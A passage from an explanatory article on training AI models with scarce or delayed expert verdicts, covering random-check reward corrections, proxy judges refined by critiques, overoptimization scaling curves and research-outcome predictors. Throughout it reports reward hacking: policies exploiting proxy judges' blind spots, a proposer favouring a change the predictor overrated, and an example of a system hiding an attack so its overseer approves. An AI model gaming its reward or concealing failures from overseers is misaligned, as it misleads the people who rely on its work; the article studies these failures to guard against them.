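which in this example is 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. That is a standard deviation of 1.5 for a quantity that should lie between 0 and 1. At one check in a hundred the variance is about 25, and at one in 25,000 it is about 6,250, with a standard deviation of 79. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would tame such numbers, but it would bias the average, as it does with forecasts.

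A bad fast signal can be worse than none. If the developer had set f to zero for every answer, the variance in the example would have been 0.09 × 9 = 0.81, about a third as much. The variance shrinks as f gets closer to the slow verdict, so the developer can apply Evans's idea by training a predictor of the slow verdict and using its prediction as f. If past verdicts show that answers with a click score of 0.8 usually get a slow verdict of about 0.35, using 0.35 cuts the variance to 0.0225. Errors in the predictor then add noise but no bias, as long as the developer trains it on different verdicts from the ones used for the correction.

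When statisticians use the same approach to estimate an average, they call it prediction-powered inference. They average the predictions over a large set of cases, then add the average error from a small set with reliable labels. *AutoEval Done Right* applies this to testing AI models, using many labels written by AI and a few written by people. In its experiments, which included ranking chatbots from human votes, combining them gave more accurate estimates and narrower margins of error than traditional methods.

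How much the fast signal saves depends on how well it predicts. Let u be the average squared gap between fast signal and slow verdict, divided by the variance of the slow verdicts. For estimating an average score, each slow verdict then does the work of

1 / (p + (1 − p) × u)

verdicts used alone. With one check in ten and a fast signal that leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, that comes to about 3.1. The predictors in the Oxford and Ought experiment were nowhere near that good. With 10% of the slow judgments kept, the pooled regression left roughly 78% of the variance unexplained on the puzzles and 92% on the claims. A hundred slow judgments combined with predictions like these would do the work of about 125 on the puzzles and 108 on the claims.

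The formula also works only if the developer chooses the checks at random and knows each case's chance of being checked, so relying on volunteers can skew the result. Suppose 70% of the chatbot's car buyers are content, and a developer emails all of them a survey a year later. If 5% of the content buyers and 20% of the disappointed ones reply, the overall response rate is 9.5%. A developer who treats the replies as a random 9.5% sample, and whose fast signal is 0.8 for everyone, will get a corrected average of 37% instead of 70%. Paying a few randomly chosen buyers to report back would avoid this, if nearly all of them agreed.

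Random checks reduce the cost of slow verdicts but not the wait. The developer could train on the fast signal in March and apply the correction the following March, but the model would have trained on an uncorrected signal for a year. The answer would also be stale by then, and any weight correcting for that would multiply the tenfold weight from the sampling. The method is better suited to the mechanic's opinion, which is expensive but can arrive within the week.

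### Predicting a judge who seldom rules

*Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (Gooen, 2018) proposed a similar arrangement for groups of people. In its example, Samantha is excellent at scoring research papers from 1 to 10 but can't read them all. Other people spend a month predicting her scores for 100 papers, and she then scores ten chosen at random. Nobody knows beforehand which ten, so the predictors have reason to take all 100 seriously. After several rounds, outsiders can see how accurate the predictors are and how best to combine their forecasts. Software could eventually learn to make the predictions too.

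Gooen pointed out that the judge could then be much more thorough. A reviewer who usually spends 4 hours on every paper might instead review one in ten and spend 40 hours on each. The total would still be 400 hours per 100 papers, but predictors would now be forecasting the result of a week's careful work.

Unlike the corrected reward, this system does not adjust individual scores for the 90 papers that Samantha never reads. If every predictor overrates well-written papers, the scores will stay too high until the predictors learn from her verdicts. The system also depends on the predictors trying to be accurate. A language model that wrote the papers and was rewarded with the predicted scores would gain from any weakness the predictors shared.

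Gooen considered letting the judge pick the most doubtful predictions instead of a random sample. This would use her time better, but predictors might then concentrate on the papers they expected her to pick. A developer can get some of the same benefit and keep the correction unbiased by checking some answers with higher probability than others, then dividing each correction by that answer's probability of being checked. Suppose the developer checks half of the answers where the fast signal is likely to be off by 0.5, and 2% of those where it is likely to be off by 0.05. The variance of the correction is then 0.25 for the first kind and about 0.12 for the second. Checking answers at a flat rate of one in ten would give a variance of 2.25 for the first kind.

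The judge may rule years later. Gooen suggested that a scientist could list 100 yes-or-no questions and promise to settle a random few of them in ten years. *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* discusses a trusted judge who decides, ten years later, how much a policy added to GDP, and suggests that organisers may be able to economize on the evaluation. The economist Robin Hanson proposed giving each scientific paper a small chance of a thorough review by historians in 30 years or so. People could trade on the result in the meantime, so a good predictor could sell at a profit without waiting for the historians. The market price would give a fast signal, but it would depend on traders' confidence that the review would happen.

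### Whether a few slow verdicts are enough

One reader of Christiano's proposals doubted that semi-supervised learning would suffice, because a few evaluations might not contain enough information to narrow down the true reward. The corrected formula doesn't resolve this, because an estimate can be right on average and still miss rare, serious errors. Suppose one car recommendation in 1,000 overlooks a dangerous fault, and the fast signal never reflects it. A random sample of 100 slow verdicts has only about a 10% chance of including such a case. Even if 100 verdicts include no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

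There is some evidence that agents can learn from sparse feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the programmed score. People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. A non-expert can see from a clip whether a simulated robot is moving properly, so the experiment shows only that a small number of quick judgments can teach a simple goal. It doesn't show whether a small number of five-day judgments could teach a complicated one.

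Christiano's own standard for the reward was also weaker than complete accuracy. He thought it might be enough for the reward to capture people's preferences as far as the system can tell. If two actions earn the same expected reward, the system should be unable to predict which one people would prefer. The car chatbot's reward must reflect the high mileage on a car it recommends, because the chatbot has that information and could learn to play it down. The reward can leave out a rattle that neither the chatbot nor anyone else could have detected.

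Spreading the slow verdicts over the whole of training is also safer than collecting them all at the start. A flaw that affects one answer in 1,000 is hard to find, but if it scores well on the fast signal, training will make it more common. Once it appears in a fifth of all answers, ten random slow verdicts have an 89% chance of including it, and 20 have a 99% chance. Spreading them out offers less protection against a flaw that is disastrous the first time it appears.

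Such training also may not be able to compete with training on a simple reward. A system whose reward is easy to compute can try out a huge number of actions. A system with an expensive overseer gets far fewer real tests, so it may have to use much of its capacity to predict what the overseer would think, and may find worse actions as a result. Christiano's cost rule keeps the evaluations affordable, but that doesn't mean the system would learn as well from them as from a simple reward.

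All of this assumes that the slow verdict is accurate. Christiano stressed that the overseer needs to understand everything the system knows about how good its action is. His example is a system that protects a computer network and earns a high reward when the network seems safe. If the system can hide an attack well enough, the overseer will approve whether they judge after five minutes or five days, and collecting more slow verdicts will only repeat the mistake.

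## Training on a cheap reward and correcting it with scarce expert grades

A language model can immediately grade a chatbot's new answers before anyone has judged them, which the best predictor in the Oxford and Ought experiment could not have done. The model's grades may be poor, but an expert can improve them by explaining what is good and bad about a sample of answers. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether several thousand such explanations could replace expert grades on every answer in training.

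In "fuzzy" tasks such as diplomacy or research on AI safety, experts can tell good work from bad but no program can. Experts can grade this work without waiting to see how events turn out, but they have time to grade only a tiny share of what a model writes.

### Rebuilding the reward as the model changes

The expert reads an answer, writes a detailed critique and gives a score out of 100. A weaker and cheaper language model, the proxy judge, learns to imitate the expert, and its scores serve as the proxy reward. Training then goes round a loop:

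1. The current policy writes new answers, and the expert critiques and scores some of them.
2. The researchers use the critiques to improve the proxy judge.
3. The policy trains on the proxy judge's scores, using GRPO.
4. The expert grades a small sample of the latest answers. If their average has not clearly fallen, training continues. If it has, training stops and the loop starts again with new answers.

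Ye and Benton tried to improve the proxy judge in two main ways. The first was to give it a rubric, a set of written grading instructions. A strong model compared the expert's grading of ten answers with the proxy judge's and wrote instructions to bring the two closer together. In one experiment, they produced 20 rubrics this way, kept the three that brought the judge's scores closest to the expert's on 800 other answers, and averaged the scores the judge gave with those three. The second was to fine-tune the proxy judge, changing its weights so that it reproduces the expert's critiques and scores. When they used fine-tuning, they skipped the check in step 4 and updated the judge at fixed intervals.

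Agreement here means the correlation between the two judges' scores after subtracting each judge's average for the same prompt, because GRPO uses only differences from that average. A proxy judge therefore does harm when it scores the worse of two answers higher, but not when it gives every answer 20 points too many.

For the car chatbot, the expert could be a mechanic. If the mechanic often objects that answers ignore a car's service history, a rubric might take 20 points off answers that leave it out. The chatbot's answers would improve at first. Later it might learn to praise the service history of every car it recommends, including cars that have none.

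### The overoptimization curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how training on a proxy reward first helps and then hurts. Measuring this with human judges would have required a very large number of labels, so they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model instead and trained proxy models on its labels.

In one set of tests they used best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The true score followed

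true score = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh the gains.

If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. It then falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and to 0, its starting value, at d = 10. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop.

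For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching a d of 5 would take about 200 billion answers per question, and a developer with such a good proxy need not worry about passing the peak. But if β is 0.3, the peak comes at a d of about 1.7, which takes only 43 answers. Both parameters may depend on the size of the proxy model and how much data it learned from.

For policy-gradient training, Gao and colleagues found a slightly different curve, d × (α − β ln d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the same curve to methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the true score, the curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the curve, so the exact shape is uncertain, but overoptimization clearly still happens without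 a separate reward model.

Neither curve shows how many expert grades a developer needs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not identify an explicit law for its effect.

The curves are also a poor guide to when to stop a particular run. When Ye and Benton trained on an unimproved proxy judge, the expert's scores rose and then fell within a few hundred steps, but the turning point varied a lot between runs. They also found the damage hard to reverse. In the rubric experiments, they therefore trained for 50 steps at a time and used 100 expert grades for each check.

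### Short stories and research plans

In the first experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B learned to write 1,000-word stories on 500 suggested topics. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read roughly 300 proposals for AI safety research and learned to write a plan for the best first experiment on each, one that a researcher could finish in about a week. In both, the proxy judge started as an untrained copy of the same model.

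Claude Opus 4.1 graded the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the plans, with no human experts involved. Ye and Benton chose graders much stronger than the policy to imitate the gap between human experts and the models they train.

To find out how much improvement was possible, they also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores for every answer, which took on the order of 100,000 grades. The average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured each method by the share of that gain it recovered.

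| Method | Stories: share of gain | Stories: saving in expert grades | Plans: share of gain | Plans: saving in expert grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy judge never improved | 8% | – | 39% | – |
| Better task instructions, no training | 0% | – | 25% | – |
| Proxy judge given new rubrics | up to 35% | 50 times fewer | about 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Proxy judge fine-tuned, fewer grades | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
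| Proxy judge fine-tuned, more grades | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | – |

On stories, rubrics recovered about 14 of the 39 points with around 3,000 expert grades, over four times the gain from the unimproved proxy judge. On plans, rubrics did no better than the unimproved judge, probably because Haiku 4.5 was already a fairly good judge. Nearly all the benefit came from the first rubric or two, and later rewrites added little in either experiment. Writing a rubric takes only ten expert grades, so most of the grades were used to check for overoptimization and choose between rubrics.

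Fine-tuning worked much better but needed more data to get started. Fine-tuning on a small number of grades made the proxy judge agree less with the expert on stories. The working version with the fewest grades used 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more in each round. Recovering the whole gain on stories took 20,000 at the start and 10,000 per round, which reduced the number of expert grades only threefold.

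The critiques mattered more than the scores. A proxy judge trained only on the expert's scores, with as much data as the largest fine-tuning run, led to overoptimization within 200 steps in every round. A judge trained on critiques without scores did as well as one trained on the same number of complete gradings. A likely reason is that a score of 62 doesn't show whether the dialogue or the ending was at fault. This is convenient for human experts, since many people find it easier to explain a weakness than to score it consistently.

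Ye and Benton also tried to choose the most informative answers for the expert to grade. They picked those on which the proxy judge's own scores varied most, or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method produced better rubrics than random selection. Random selection also lets a developer use the same grades to correct the average reward.

These results come from one or two training runs per method, and runs with identical data varied considerably. The 100% mark is also somewhat arbitrary, because training on the expert's own scores eventually made the answers too alike, and Ye and Benton chose by hand where to stop it.

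### Why the grades must be fresh

If the proxy judge rewards a flaw, training makes that flaw more common, so expert grades on newer answers provide more examples of it to train the judge on. Suppose the expert marks down stories that end by spelling out a moral, and training raises their share from 1% to 60%. Grading another 1,500 of the original stories would add 15 examples of the flaw, while grading 1,500 current ones would add 900.

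Ye and Benton tested the value of newer grades by training the original, untrained Qwen3-8B again with proxy judges saved from different rounds. Training on the second or third judge recovered the full gain, but training on the first, which had learned from expert grades only for the untrained model's stories, did not. The later judges had also learned from more grades in total, but that alone probably doesn't explain the difference. All three judges agreed with the expert about equally well on stories close to the untrained model's, and the later ones were consistently better only once the model had trained for several hundred steps.

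A developer might hope to avoid some of this work by measuring agreement on today's answers. To a first approximation, one training step changes the expert's average score by

step size × average of (expert's score × proxy judge's advantage)

where the advantage is the proxy score minus its average for that prompt. If the judges' scores are positively correlated within prompts, the expert's score should rise. In practice this estimate was too optimistic, and it usually predicted a rise even when the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that failures such as incoherence, made-up facts or excessive length can make quality collapse suddenly. In one run the stories grew enormously long and switched languages. Measuring the correlation cleanly also took about 1,000 expert grades, so it is hardly a cheap substitute for checking the results.

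Pausing training while the experts work keeps their grades up to date but adds a wait to every round. At five hours per grade, 100 mechanics would need about two weeks to produce each batch of 1,500 grades. If the developer insisted on using real repair bills instead, every round would take a year.

### Whether a model can replace the expert

The largest saving would come from using a strong model as the expert, as Ye and Benton did to keep their experiments affordable. This assumes the model's judgments resemble those of human experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that assumption for AI safety research.

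Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They worked alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. The test is to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

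Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, picking the preferred proposal 60% of the time. All the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce. The estimate for human researchers is 77%, which Baig and colleagues based on scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the original researcher. Often, a different person scored each proposal in a pair. For the 50 pairs where the same outside researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

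Opus 4.5 was among the models that scored near chance. It was also the expert in Ye and Benton's experiment on research plans, so the full recovery there shows that Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans that Opus 4.5 grades highly. It is much weaker evidence that human researchers would prefer those plans. However, the near-chance scores were on whole proposals, while Ye and Benton's experiment used detailed plans for a given proposal.

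With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and Baig and colleagues thought future models could close the gap with humans. But general ability may not be enough, because Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

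A judge that is right 60% of the time could still be useful if its mistakes were random. In 100 comparisons, it would push training the right way 60 times and the wrong way 40 times, for a net of 20 in the right direction. A judge that is right 77% of the time has a net of 54. The weaker judge would need about ten times as many comparisons to give an equally reliable signal, but a model can make those cheaply.

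But many of the mistakes follow a pattern. Models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs that came from different questions, which implies that it matched only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. A developer can average over both orders, but extra comparisons won't remove a preference for proposals that repeat the question's wording, and training would teach the policy to write more of those proposals.

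Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often looked for shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to favour. A proxy judge that learned such shortcuts would be easy to exploit.

The instructions can also change how strict a model is. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' verdicts on research proposals with experts' verdicts. With an ordinary prompt, the open model Llama-3.3-70B identified 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered weak. A more aggressive prompt raised this to 55.6%, but the model then wrongly rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals.

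Models also fall short when they propose ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the research literature of four fields through 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the fields' 2026 papers. The agents were better at finding the directions researchers pursued than at turning those directions into the concrete approaches researchers chose. This form of backdating needs no expert graders, but it rewards ideas for resembling what a field did next, even when the field was following a fashion or making a mistake.

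Human experts grade less consistently than Opus did in Ye and Benton's experiments. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 or 5 points. The researchers in TASTE agreed on 53% of comparisons before discussion, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised this to 68%, and the 77% applies only after removing close calls as well. In the recorded discussions, 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, which more careful reading would fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% from different views of what makes research valuable.

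More time might reduce some of these disagreements. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, which is ten minutes per proposal. One reader of the forum post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion, and also thought the models had too few resources. More time would not settle the disagreements about how techniques will behave, because those depend on experiments that nobody has run.

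## Research ideas scored by predicted experiment results

A language model can propose an experiment in seconds, but people may need weeks to find out whether the idea works. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used 35 ideas for getting better answers out of language models, all from an earlier study. Researchers had spent an average of 103.4 hours carrying out each one.

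Experiments that a computer can run unattended are quicker but still expensive. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, give the example of training a small language model with 486 million parameters, which takes about 45 hours on one B200, a leading Nvidia chip. Training a model to propose better experiments might require scores for 25,600 proposals, and running an experiment of that size for each would cost over $16 million. The results would still show only that a change worked in one setting, and its worth to the field might not be clear for years.

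Research ideas are in one respect easier to score than car advice, because a researcher can run two proposed changes from the same starting point and compare the results. The researcher could get a true verdict on almost any proposal this way, but has the resources to test only a few.

### Predicting which idea will work

Wen and colleagues tested whether a model could predict the results of experiments without running them. They took pairs of methods compared in the same conference paper and asked which one did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. They then tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, which is a form of backdating.

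The trained system was right on 77% of the pairs, while GPT-4.1 without the training scored about 52%. Other leading models also scored near 50%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. But they asked each question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that answered at random each time would score only 25%, so the untrained models may have done better than chance.

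The comparison with people is much smaller, with 45 pairs about language models. The system got 29 right, and a majority vote of five experts got 22. Picking the best expert on each topic after seeing the results gave 27. On 33 pairs made from the unpublished ideas and the methods they were meant to improve on, the system got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the system can judge truly new ideas.

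*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on leaderboard results matched or beat leading general models at predicting which research ideas would perform better. It suggests using the small models as reward models but does not measure how well they would work in generating ideas.

A predictor can also learn from past experiments without training, by reading their records in its prompt. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* with 2,653 experiments that used 171,862 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. They define a research world model as one that reads a description of an experimental set-up and a proposed change, then predicts how much the change will help.

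The predictor was mostly Claude Opus 5. The score shows how closely its ranking of proposals matched the measured ranking, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Records from the same set-up raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test, records from other set-ups raised it from 0.63 to 0.73. Adding records helped much more than raising the reasoning effort. On one set-up, going from the lowest to the highest effort raised the score from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89.

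Past results from other set-ups can still mislead a cruder predictor. One comparison method predicted each result from the most similar past changes. It predicted that a variant of Muon, a rule for updating a model's weights, would improve a small model called NanoChat by 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The variant made NanoChat worse by 0.036. Most similar changes had helped in the other set-ups, but NanoChat already used Muon. Opus 5, without seeing any records, predicted that the variant would make NanoChat worse by 0.035, presumably because it could work out how the change would affect that particular recipe.

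### Training a model on predicted gains

Lin and colleagues used this kind of predictor to provide the reward in LM2LM, a system with three parts. The proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, suggests changes to how a small language model is built or trained, and is the only part they train. The predictor, GPT-6 Sol, estimates how much each change would help. The builder, GPT-6 Astra, turns selected proposals into code for real experiments.

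Each task specifies a small model, a training budget and a standard recipe. The proposer also sees up to eight earlier proposals for the task and their results. The gain from a proposal is the standard recipe's error minus the error after the change, and the basic reward is

predicted gain ÷ τ, limited to between −6 and +6

Here τ is a typical size for differences on that task, set to the larger of the variation between repeated runs of the standard recipe and the spread of recent predictions. If τ is 0.004 bits per byte, a predicted gain of 0.010 scores 2.5. A wildly optimistic prediction of 0.100 would score 25, but the score is capped at 6 so that a few extreme predictions don't dominate the training.

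The proposer writes eight proposals at a time, and those with less common approaches within the group earn a small bonus. A repeat of an earlier proposal scores one point below the worst new one. A proposal that the builder can't implement gets −6, so the proposer can't avoid a bad score by submitting broken work, the way Composer did.

Lin and colleagues began with 100 real experiments and put the results in the predictor's prompt. They then trained the proposer for 96 updates, collecting 2,048 new proposals every eight updates. After updates 16, 40 and 64, they ran the current proposals that the predictor rated highest (31, 38 and 31 of them, respectively) and added the results to the predictor's prompt. In total, 200 real experiments supported about 25,000 predicted rewards.

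Based on the reported costs, a prediction cost three to four cents and a real experiment about $200. Testing every proposal with a real experiment would have cost around $5 million. The experiments that were run, the predictions and the computing to train the proposer cost about $56,000 in total.

For the final test, each proposer wrote four proposals for each of 78 situations from ten tasks it had not trained on. Lin and colleagues then ran the proposals. Sixty situations involved ordinary models, which write from left to right, and 18 involved diffusion models, which fill in masked words. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte for the ordinary models and hundredths of a nat per token, a similar measure, for the diffusion models.

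| Proposer | Average gain, ordinary | Best of four, ordinary | Harmful proposals, ordinary | Average gain, diffusion | Harmful proposals, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | 11.4 | 70% | −4.2 | 60% |
| The same, reading 300 real results | 4.0 | 16.5 | 41% | 4.0 | 14% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 8.8 | 53% | 2.0 | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol, reading 300 real results | 6.2 | 11.3 | 30% | 4.9 | 0% |
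| Qwen3.8-27B after LM2LM training | 17.1 | 23.4 | 39% | 7.1 | 8% |

The trained model's average gain on ordinary models corresponds to a 1.3% reduction in error. It also did better than GPT-6 Sol, the much stronger model that supplied its rewards.

However, the gains were very uneven. Of the 60 ordinary situations, the 12 involving Qwen3 models provided about four-fifths of the total gain. Without them, the trained model's average falls to 4.4, against 3.1 for the best alternative. On NanoChat, its average proposal made results slightly worse (−1.9), while GPT-6 Sol with records achieved a small gain of 0.7. There was little room for improvement on NanoChat, since no method's best proposals beat the standard recipe by much more than chance variation.

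The large Qwen3 result does not depend on training with Qwen3 records. Lin and colleagues trained another copy without them, and its average gain on Qwen3 was 53.7, compared with 21.6 for the best alternative. But the copy beat that alternative in only 62.5% of the situations, so a few big successes account for much of the difference. All the models in the final tests had fewer than 500 million parameters, and a change that helps at that size may not help a model hundreds of times larger.

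### How training finds the predictor's mistakes

Given two proposals for the same situation, the predictor picked the better one between 61% and 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That was accurate enough for training because Lin and colleagues kept updating the predictor's records. When they left the original 100 records unchanged and extended training to 128 updates, its accuracy fell from 72% to 37%.

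This is overoptimization, with the predicted experiment result as the proxy reward. The predictor can become worse than chance once most groups contain a change it overrates, because it regularly ranks that change first when it belongs near the bottom.

One proposed change to NanoChat altered how much text the model processes before each weight update. None of the first 100 experiments included this change. The predictor gave it a reward between +0.7 and +1.25, but it earned about −1.46 in real tests. With fixed records, the share of NanoChat proposals that included the change rose from 30% to 79% by update 64. In the main version, seven such proposals were tested in the first round of checks, and five did worse than the standard recipe. The predictor then gave the change about −1.66, and the share of proposals that included it fell to 8%.

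A predictor's accuracy on past ideas gives little protection against a proposer that learns to exploit it. Wen and colleagues had a model suggest features their predictor might be relying on, such as complexity or narrow specialization, and kept 289 for testing. On average, the predictor was right on 81% of pairs where the winning idea had more of the feature and 69% of pairs where it did not. They call this robust, which is reasonable for a predictor facing a fixed test, but a proposer trained on the predictor's scores would still have an incentive to add complexity to bad ideas.

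The choice of experiments also matters. When Lin and colleagues ran a random selection of current proposals instead of the highest-rated ones, the average gain on ordinary models fell from 17.1 to 10.8. This was partly because one randomly chosen experiment replaced a component of a model called OLMo and improved its result by 1.4%. The measurement was real, but the predictor generalized too far from it and began to favour the replacement, which ended up in 53% of the test proposals for OLMo and made the models worse on average.

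Yet keeping the same 200 records throughout, half of them collected at random beforehand, gave 14.8, better than updating the predictor with random checks and not far behind the main method. So some of the differences between these versions may be due to chance.

If only the highest-rated proposals are checked, a good idea that the predictor rates too low never gets tested. No result corrects the mistake, and the proposer learns to stop suggesting the idea. This is most likely to happen to ideas least like anything in the records. A developer could reserve some experiments for low-rated proposals, but the test with random checks suggests that this may slow progress somewhat in the short run.

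Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, use real experiments to correct the scores rather than to correct the predictor. They trained AI agents to write programs for data-science competitions, and an untrained copy of the same model predicted how well each program would do. They proved that a consistent bias in the predictions can leave a performance gap that further training cannot remove.

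To correct the predictions, they run the programs in about 10% of the groups. The method compares each real result with its prediction and uses these comparisons to adjust all the predicted scores. It also gives groups with real results roughly twice the weight of the others, and more if the predictions get worse. With this method, the larger of their two agents reached the 21.6th percentile of the competition leaderboards on average, compared with 18.8 when trained on real results alone and 16.1 when trained on uncorrected predictions. The method used 349 hours of computing, while training on real results alone used 1,174.

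The adjustment can stretch or shrink the gaps between predicted scores, but it never puts a lower prediction above a higher one, and the proof doesn't remove this limit. If programs predicted to score 0.8 usually score 0.5, the adjustment could correct for that, but it couldn't correct a predictor that ranks the worse of two programs higher. Adding results to the predictor's prompt can change its rankings, as it did with NanoChat. The evidence for both approaches comes from overlapping groups at Amazon, and nobody has yet compared them on the same tasks.

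### Training on experiments that someone really ran

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, ran every idea instead of predicting its result. They trained the open model Qwen3-30B to propose improvements on two tasks and had another model write the code. The first task was to improve a method for teaching mathematics to a small model, and each update used 256 ideas running on 256 chips. The second was to improve the training of a small language model within 25 minutes, and each update used 128 ideas running on 1,024 chips, or up to 430 hours of chip time per update and 29,000 hours over the whole run.

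This removes the predictor's errors, but the results were still disappointing. On the mathematics task, the average accuracy of the proposed ideas rose from 25% to 34%, still below the standard method's 48%. Ideas whose code failed counted as zero, so the average could rise without the ideas getting any better. If every working idea scored 45%, raising the share that worked from 56% to 76% would account for the whole improvement.

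The best ideas did not clearly improve from round to round, which matters more because a research team needs only one excellent idea. The model had learned to propose safe ideas. On the second task, two simple changes accounted for 51 of the first 128 ideas and 119 of the last 128. The model also thought for less time before answering, probably because ideas from longer thinking were harder to implement and failed more often.

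Lin and colleagues address this problem by rewarding uncommon approaches and penalizing repeats, and their training raised both the average result and the best result out of four proposals. Si and colleagues also tried penalizing similar ideas, but stopped after seeing no clear benefit in the early rounds.

Evolutionary search, which doesn't change any weights, worked better than training. In this search, a model reads earlier ideas with their results, then writes variations on the good ones and some new ideas. Within ten rounds, this raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% that the best student achieved on the same problem in a Stanford course. On the second task, it cut the time needed to train the language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though human experts had reached 2.1. These gains show that experiment results can be useful even when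 they are used only in a prompt. They don't show that search is better than training in general, because the search used stronger models than the training experiment did.

### Results from a laboratory

Laboratory experiments take time as well as money. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to make a protein more cheaply outside living cells. GPT-5 chose mixtures of ingredients, robots combined them and measured how much protein each mixture produced, and the system returned the measurements to GPT-5 in a data file. GPT-5 then analysed the measurements and designed the next round.

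Six rounds took six months and tested 29,527 mixtures, though OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives a count of more than 36,000. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698. Smith and colleagues describe no change to GPT-5's weights, so the results affected only its input for the next round.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from that feedback, because the biggest changes to the set-up came just before the jump in performance. After the third round, the team improved two of the main ingredients, the DNA and the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, tools for analysing data and the paper that described the previous record.

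At one round a month, the 96 updates in LM2LM would take eight years, so a developer might prefer prompts to training here. *LabApprentice* (2026) also leaves the weights unchanged. Its laboratory robot saves working programs after each experiment and uses them to build others in later runs.

Some laboratory results change a model's weights. The review *Steering generative models for protein design* describes a model that writes protein sequences and learned from laboratory measurements to produce brighter versions of CreiLOV, a fluorescent protein. The training rewards a single measurable property and limits how far the model may drift from its original behaviour.

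### Citations as a reward

An experiment can show that an idea works, but it can't show whether other researchers will find it useful. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations to judge this. It pairs papers from the same field and year and labels the one with significantly more citations as having the better idea. A model called Scientific Judge learns to pick the more cited paper in each pair from their titles and abstracts. Its judgments then serve as the reward for training a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose new ideas.

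The citations already exist, so training doesn't have to wait for them. Pairing papers from the same year gives both the same time to collect citations, so a recent paper isn't treated as a failure for having fewer than an older one. Papers whose value people recognize late still lose the comparison if the citations are counted too soon.

Researchers may cite a paper because its method works, but also because its authors are famous, its topic is fashionable or its dataset is convenient. A paper with a mistake can collect citations from people correcting it, while a careful experiment that shows others an approach doesn't work may get very few. Comparing papers within a field removes some of these influences but leaves most of them.

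Published papers also exclude most ideas that failed in their first experiment. Without a paper, these ideas have no citations, so the judge rarely encounters them. A model rewarded by that judge could learn to propose ideas that would attract attention if they worked, without learning which ones will work.

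## Whether to train on far-off outcomes at all

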